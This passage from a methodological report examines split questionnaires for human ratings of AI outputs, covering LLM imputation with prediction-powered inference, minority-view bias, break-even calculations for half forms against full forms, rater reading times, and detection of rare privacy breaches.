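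Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the block rule by sorting the 68 economics questions into 14 blocks. The rule reduced squared error by 24.6%. They warn against comparing this with the earlier 11.4%, because the budget was now measured in people instead of answers. A person with a block of 16 questions used as much of the budget as a person with one question. When they held the number of answers constant, the gain from allocation was about the same as before.

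The rule's importance weights and costs need care with AI outputs. If nearly every reply is harmless, harm scores hardly vary, and with equal weights the rule would assign few people to rate harm. The developer has to give harm a larger weight to reflect how serious it would be to miss a harmful reply. The rule also assumes that each block has a separate cost, but a second block costs less when the same rater has already read the reply.

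The rule is designed for estimating averages and doesn't ensure pair coverage, so some forms should still contain two blocks. The software should also choose the replies for each block at random, because the correction for the LLM's error depends on it.

### Hybrid panels

In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) propose using AI models to answer the questions that a split questionnaire leaves out. A panel is a group of people who take part in repeated surveys. In a hybrid panel, each person would answer some blocks of questions and an LLM would answer the rest for them. The blocks would rotate so that people eventually answer every block and researchers can compare the LLM's answers with theirs. Romberg and colleagues would use PPI or a similar method to correct the averages. They also want the panel to label short texts, which would make it similar to an AI feedback project.

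Nobody has yet tested the central idea in such a panel. The August 2026 paper reports a pilot with 1,201 people in Germany, but it covered only recruitment. In the pilot, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary panel and 69% a hybrid one. Those willing to join the hybrid panel had more positive attitudes towards AI, leaned further to the right and were more often men. The LLM would therefore learn from an unrepresentative group unless the researchers corrected for this.

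Some related work uses LLMs to fill gaps in existing surveys. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) found that when LLMs filled gaps using examples from the data, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. It did not test whether PPI would fix this. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) deleted either scattered answers or a whole block from 189 people's responses about disaster preparedness. But it deleted the block only for people who met at least two criteria for vulnerability, whereas a split questionnaire would omit it for people chosen at random.

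One advantage of a rotating design over these tests is that it keeps producing new human answers to check the LLM against. But opinions can change between surveys, so a mismatch could mean the person changed their mind. In a rating project, the reply stays the same, and a rater can score the missing block a few days later.

### Whether machine answers erase minority views

A serious objection to all these methods is that LLMs may reproduce the majority's opinion and miss everyone else's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones on many social issues, and minority views were underrepresented or missing. In the political survey used by Ye and Yoganarasimhan, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same answer for every respondent on the 2024 presidential vote and on several questions about Gaza.

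Evidence from labelling tasks is mixed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no strong demographic bias. Disagreement among human raters was by far the best predictor of disagreement between them and the LLM. But in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human ratings of how offensive online comments were, and found large errors for particular age groups. Depending on the prompt, confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2 alone contained an age group's true average 12% to 53% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the group, the figure was 13%.

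Human ratings can repair much of this. With PPI, the intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Mehrotra and colleagues then tried collecting more human ratings from the groups for which the LLM seemed least reliable, mainly people aged 50 and over:

| Average error, percentage points | PPI, random raters | PPI, more raters from poorly predicted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, people aged 50 and over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
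| Offensiveness, average of all age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Politeness, people aged 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of all age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |

The estimates for older people improved a little, but the average over all groups got worse because the extra ratings came out of the same budget. With only 20 trials, the small gain for offensiveness could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from using any human ratings to correct the LLM.

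A developer has to correct the LLM's ratings separately for each group of raters. Suppose 90% of raters would give a joke a 4 for tastefulness, 10% would give it a 2, and the LLM gives it a 4. Over many such jokes, a correction based on all raters gives the right overall average of 3.8, but doesn't show that one group strongly disagrees. A random sample of 200 ratings contains about 20 from the smaller group. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the smaller group's average is 0.22 from human ratings alone, compared with 0.07 for the majority. An LLM that predicts the smaller group badly can hardly reduce that error, so a developer who cares about the group's view has to recruit more of its members.

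The correction also applies only to averages, so it leaves the scores of individual replies unchanged. If a reply offends a minority and no member of that minority rated it, its only score is still the LLM's. A developer can at least estimate how often replies offend each group by applying the same method to the share of that group's ratings that mark a reply as offensive.

Even accurate estimates may not be an adequate substitute for human participation. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that decisions in some high-stakes settings are legitimate only if the affected communities take part directly, and recommends regular human audits wherever LLMs estimate people's views.

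## The cases compared through one design: twelve attributes on a fixed budget

The main cases differ in what they omit, in whether chance decided the omissions, and in what the ratings or answers are for:

| Case | What the design omits | Random gaps? | What fills the gaps | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP | Most blocks of test questions | Yes | Item response model, plausible values | Group averages |
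| PISA 2012 | One of three blocks of attitude scales | Yes | Imputation, in later reanalyses | Averages, links with test results |
| Three-form surveys | One of three blocks of questions | Yes | Multiple imputation or maximum likelihood | Averages and relationships |
| Creativity ratings, by Forthmann and colleagues | Some raters for each response | Yes | Judge response model | A score for each response |
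| Sparrow | Most rules for each conversation | No | Classifier that reads the text | Training |
| ArmoRM | Attributes that a dataset did not cover | No | Predictions from the text | Training |
| Marformer, by Singh and colleagues | Most raters for each conversation | Assumed | Neural network that uses other ratings | Single ratings |
| LLM judge with a human sample, by Kim | Human ratings of most outputs | Yes | LLM scores, corrected | Averages |

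The table omits the experiments on generated text and tweets because they varied which attributes appeared together but did not try to fill in missing data. No project in the table gave random sets of attributes to people judging AI outputs. The design below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers, and measured times replace some of them later.

### Six forms

A developer wants ratings on the same twelve attributes as before, but now sorts them into four blocks of three and keeps closely related attributes apart:

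| Block | Attributes |
|---|---|
| A | accuracy, clarity, likelihood of harm |
| B | completeness, tone, severity of harm |
| C | reasoning, length, bias |
| D | relevance, format, privacy |

Each rater sees two blocks per output, so there are six forms: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The software picks a form at random for each output. Accuracy is on three of the six forms, so half of the outputs get an accuracy rating. Accuracy and tone appear together only on form AB, so their pair coverage is 1/6.

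Suppose a rater needs 60 seconds to read an output and 10 seconds to rate each attribute. A full form then takes 180 seconds and a half form takes 120. With 300 hours of rater time, the developer can choose between these two plans:

| | Full forms | Half forms |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Hours spent reading | 100 | 150 |
| Ratings per attribute | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Outputs with ratings on both of two attributes, same block | 6,000 | 4,500 |
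| Outputs with ratings on both of two attributes, different blocks | 6,000 | 1,500 |

Half forms cover more outputs but produce fewer ratings, because raters spend 50 more hours reading. The correlations between attributes lose the most precision. Of the 66 pairs the twelve attributes form, 54 combine attributes from different blocks. If the analyst uses only outputs with both ratings, the standard error of a weak correlation for these 54 pairs is about 0.026 with half forms and 0.013 with full forms.

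Most of the earlier survey calculations assumed that cost is proportional to the number of questions. Real surveys also have fixed costs, such as finding people who will answer at all, and Chipperfield and Steel (2009), in *Design and estimation for split questionnaire surveys*, note that the gain from splitting depends on how costs behave. Sarraf and Jony (2026), in *Improving College Student Survey Response Rates*, invited about 63,000 American students who had ignored an earlier survey. Some got the full 109 questions and others got one of five short forms with 14 to 20. Among final-year students, the average response rate across colleges was 4.6% for the short forms and 3.0% for the long one. For every 1,000 students invited, the short forms would therefore give at most 920 answers (46 people answering 20 questions each), while the long form would give 3,270 if all 30 respondents finished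 it. Sarraf and Jony's preliminary analysis also suggests that the long form collected more answers in total.

### The break-even rule

For estimating averages, half forms provide 4,500 ratings per attribute against 6,000. They can match the precision of 6,000 ratings only if an auxiliary variable, known for all 9,000 outputs, helps predict the missing ratings. By the precision formula for split questionnaires, the effective sample size is 9,000 / (2 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in an attribute's ratings that the auxiliary variable explains. This is 5,143 at an R² of 0.25, 6,000 at 0.5 and 7,200 at 0.75, so half forms break even at an R² of 0.5, or a correlation of 0.71.

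For other reading and rating times, half forms are at least as precise if

R² ≥ 2 − (time for a full form / time for a half form)

If reading takes r seconds and each rating takes s seconds, the right-hand side equals r / (r + 6s), the share of time on a half form that the rater spends reading. With 10 seconds of reading instead of 60, the share falls to 10/70, or about 0.14.

The rule favours half forms too much when the auxiliary variable comes from an LLM judge. An LLM can score outputs that no person reads, and a project with full forms can use those scores too. Suppose the LLM scores 50,000 outputs with an R² of 0.5. By Kim's formula, the effective sample size is about 10,700 with full forms and 8,300 with half forms. Full forms give more precise averages at any R² below 1 whenever both plans can use the same LLM scores for the same pool of outputs.

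The rule does apply to information that exists only for outputs a rater has read, such as an overall score on every form. Asking for that score takes time, and if it adds 10 seconds to both forms, the break-even R² rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

The other attributes on the form can also take the place of an auxiliary variable. If all pairs of the twelve attributes were equally correlated, half forms would break even under maximum likelihood at a correlation of about 0.59. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 correlate well above that level, while the criteria in the Russian evaluation correlate far below it.

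### Measured reading and rating times

The invented times are reasonable for a chatbot's reply of moderate length. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies, estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so a rater can read about 240 words in 60 seconds. An ordinary stand-alone survey question takes about 10 seconds, according to Pew Research Center's *How we keep our online surveys from running too long*. Questions in a larger set tend to be quicker. Rating an attribute could take longer than answering a survey question if the rater has to look something up.

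Totals from real projects are similar. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took an average of 56 to 57 seconds to read an item and give one judgment. The safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (2023) took a median of 120 seconds per conversation for all the questions together. That dataset includes a time stamp for every answer, which may allow reading time to be separated from rating time.

A few projects reveal something about the balance between the two:

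- *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports about 10 seconds to rate an image caption, with reading a significant part of that.
- *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) had people compare pairs of robot videos. Judging several attributes per pair was about 50% faster per label than giving a single preference, because the viewing time was shared. On one task people gave about five labels per pair. If "50% faster" means half the time, viewing a pair took about 1.7 times as long as one judgment.
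- Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, had raters score short answers about climate change on eight attributes. For most systems, the first reading took longer than rating all four attributes of presentation, such as style and tone. The other four, such as accuracy and completeness, took longer as a group.
- CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked for a preference between two long replies, which took 419 seconds. Marking the passages that raters liked or disliked, with reasons, brought the total to only 455 seconds. They attribute this to the careful reading that both tasks require.

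Applied to the twelve-attribute design, these times give very different thresholds:

| Material | Assumption | Break-even R² |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Reading takes 5 of the 10 seconds | 0.14 |
| Pairs of robot videos | Viewing takes as long as 1.7 judgments | 0.22 |
| Short climate answers | Reading takes as long as 4 ratings | 0.40 |
| Replies of 240 words | 60 seconds to read, 10 per rating | 0.50 |
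| Pairs of long replies | Half the detailed feedback saves 18 of 455 seconds | 0.96 |

Long outputs do not always favour full forms. In the Russian evaluation, each attribute took 3.1 minutes, including the written reasons. If a first reading took two minutes, the break-even R² would be only about 0.10.

Average times also hide large differences between raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read two stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six attributes. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest person and 418 for the slowest. At the 260 words a minute that Brysbaert gives for fiction, just reading the pair would take about 230 seconds, so the fastest rater read at more than twice the usual speed or skipped parts.

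Raters often seem to skip text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters looked at only about 58% of the words, and that those who agreed with each other covered no more of the text than those who disagreed. This complicates the assumption that reading a reply takes a fixed amount of time. A rater may skim a reply to rate only tone and length, but read it twice to rate accuracy.

A developer can avoid most of these complications by running a pilot that randomly assigns full and half forms and records the total times. If full forms take 170 seconds on average and half forms take 130, the break-even R² is 2 − 170/130 = 0.69. The developer doesn't need to know how much of that time was reading. The pilot should include both good and poor outputs, because Bulian and colleagues found that low ratings took longer than high ones, partly because their raters had to say what was wrong.

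### What the rule assumes

The comparison assumes that outputs are plentiful. If the developer has only 6,000, half forms cannot increase the number of outputs rated. They reduce the work from 300 hours to 200, but also reduce the ratings per attribute from 6,000 to 3,000.

It also assumes one rating per output. This is often a good choice when the goal is to rank systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with a fixed number of ratings, rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But on safety data, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for two of its metrics and a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best split was 100 ratings for each of 10 conversations or 40 for each of 25, depending on the resampling method. A project that studies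 disagreement among people may therefore need many ratings of each output, whichever form it uses.

Finally, the rule assumes that a rating from a half form is as good as one from a full form. If shorter forms make ratings less noisy, half forms can break even with a weaker auxiliary variable. A 10% reduction in the variance of the ratings lowers the break-even R² from 0.50 to 0.33, and a 25% reduction lowers it to zero.

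Bias matters even more with this many ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of an average is 0.013 with 6,000 ratings and 0.015 with 4,500. If full forms shift the average by more than 0.0075 points and half forms do not shift it, half forms have the smaller total error. In the experiment by Peytchev and Peytcheva, asking questions late changed the averages by 0.04 to 0.74 points on a seven-point scale.

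That experiment probably exaggerates the effect for raters, who may work for hours with either form. The shift could also go the other way, if seeing all twelve attributes helps raters tell them apart. Still, even a small context effect could outweigh the difference in precision that the break-even rule measures.

### Labels for single outputs

An R² of 0.5 is enough for half forms to estimate averages as well as full forms, but it is too low to judge a single reply. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a predicted rating has a typical error of √0.5, or 0.71 points.

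The developer could collect the missing ratings by giving the other two blocks to a second rater, but that person has to read the output too. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), a study of image descriptions, likewise counts viewing time once for each person when it models the time for several people working in parallel. Two half forms take 240 seconds where one full form takes 180, so 300 hours would give complete labels for 4,500 outputs instead of 6,000. Full forms are the better choice for a developer who needs a score for every attribute of every output, unless raters do clearly better work with short ones.

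### Rare safety violations

If one reply in 1,000 reveals someone's private information, the developer can expect six breaches among the 6,000 replies that get a full form. With half forms, raters check only 4,500 replies for privacy, and the developer can expect 4.5 breaches among them.

Imputation helps little here. An LLM judge that flags 2% of all replies and catches 80% of the breaches would be a useful detector, but its flags would explain only about 3% of the variance in whether a reply contains a breach, far below the break-even value. Predicting a small chance of a breach for every unchecked reply also doesn't identify which reply contains one.

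The developer can fix this by adding the privacy question to the three forms that lack it. The average form then takes 125 seconds, so raters can read 8,640 replies in 300 hours and check all of them for privacy. They can expect to see 8.6 breaches, more than with full forms. Each of the nine attributes outside block D loses only a few ratings, getting 4,320 instead of 4,500. A separate form with only the privacy question would take 70 seconds and cover about 15,400 replies in the same 300 hours.

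These figures count every breach that raters read, but people overlook some faults. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers with one deliberate fault each and gave them to three raters. At least one rater found the fault in 83% of cases, at least two in 60%, and all three in 33%, so the average rater found about 59%. An AI-written critique of each answer raised this to about 71%. The faults were of many kinds, such as repetition or missing detail, so the rates for privacy breaches could be quite different. But if raters missed four breaches in ten, an estimate from single ratings would be 40% too low.

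To find as many breaches as possible, raters should start with the replies the LLM flagged. In a pool of 100,000 replies with 100 breaches, it would flag 2,000 replies, including 80 of the breaches. Checking all 2,000 for privacy alone would take 39 hours. The developer also needs a random sample of the other 98,000 to estimate how many breaches the LLM missed.

### A full-form check sample and other safeguards

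A developer who chooses half forms should still give the full form to a random sample of outputs. Completing 600 full forms takes 30 hours, which leaves 270 hours for 8,100 half forms. Each attribute then gets 4,650 ratings, slightly more than with half forms alone, and pairs from different blocks get 1,950 joint ratings instead of 1,500. The only loss is that raters read 8,700 outputs instead of 9,000.

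The developer can use the sample to check whether the half forms change the ratings. For each attribute, the difference between the average rating on the full form and the average on the half forms has a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Smaller differences could go unnoticed, and one or two of the twelve attributes might appear to differ by chance.

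To find out which form is better, the developer could plant known faults, as Bulian and colleagues did, and compare how many of the faults raters catch with each form.

Some outputs should also go to a second rater with the same form, and the pairs of raters should vary so that they connect all the raters. Doing this for 450 outputs takes 15 hours and gives about 225 pairs of ratings for each attribute. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* explains how to calculate agreement when raters overlap only partly by design, and includes code. With both the 600 full forms and these second ratings, each attribute still gets 4,425 first ratings, less than 2% below the original 4,500.

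The software should record the form, the order of the attributes and the time of each answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* recorded interface use in the background, which added no time. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes a free rating platform that randomises or counterbalances the order of outputs, logs events and flags sessions with implausibly fast or uniform answers. The platform also fixes a study's structure once data collection begins, which prevents the kind of change that confused NAEP's results in 1986. The developer would probably have to add an extension to rotate the attribute blocks.

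The developer should review a flagged session before deciding whether to delete its ratings. In the study of stories, the researchers kept one very fast rater because that person had long experience of reading literature quickly and worked at a steady pace.

The analyst can also use the full forms to test the imputation, the way Singh and colleagues tested Marformer. The analyst can hide two blocks on each of the 600 full forms, to imitate a half form, and predict the 3,600 hidden ratings with a model that must not have seen them during training. The analyst should compare the model's errors with those from predicting each attribute's average, and check whether the completed data reproduce the real averages and correlations. The analyst should do this separately for each attribute, since good predictions of clarity could mask poor predictions of harm.
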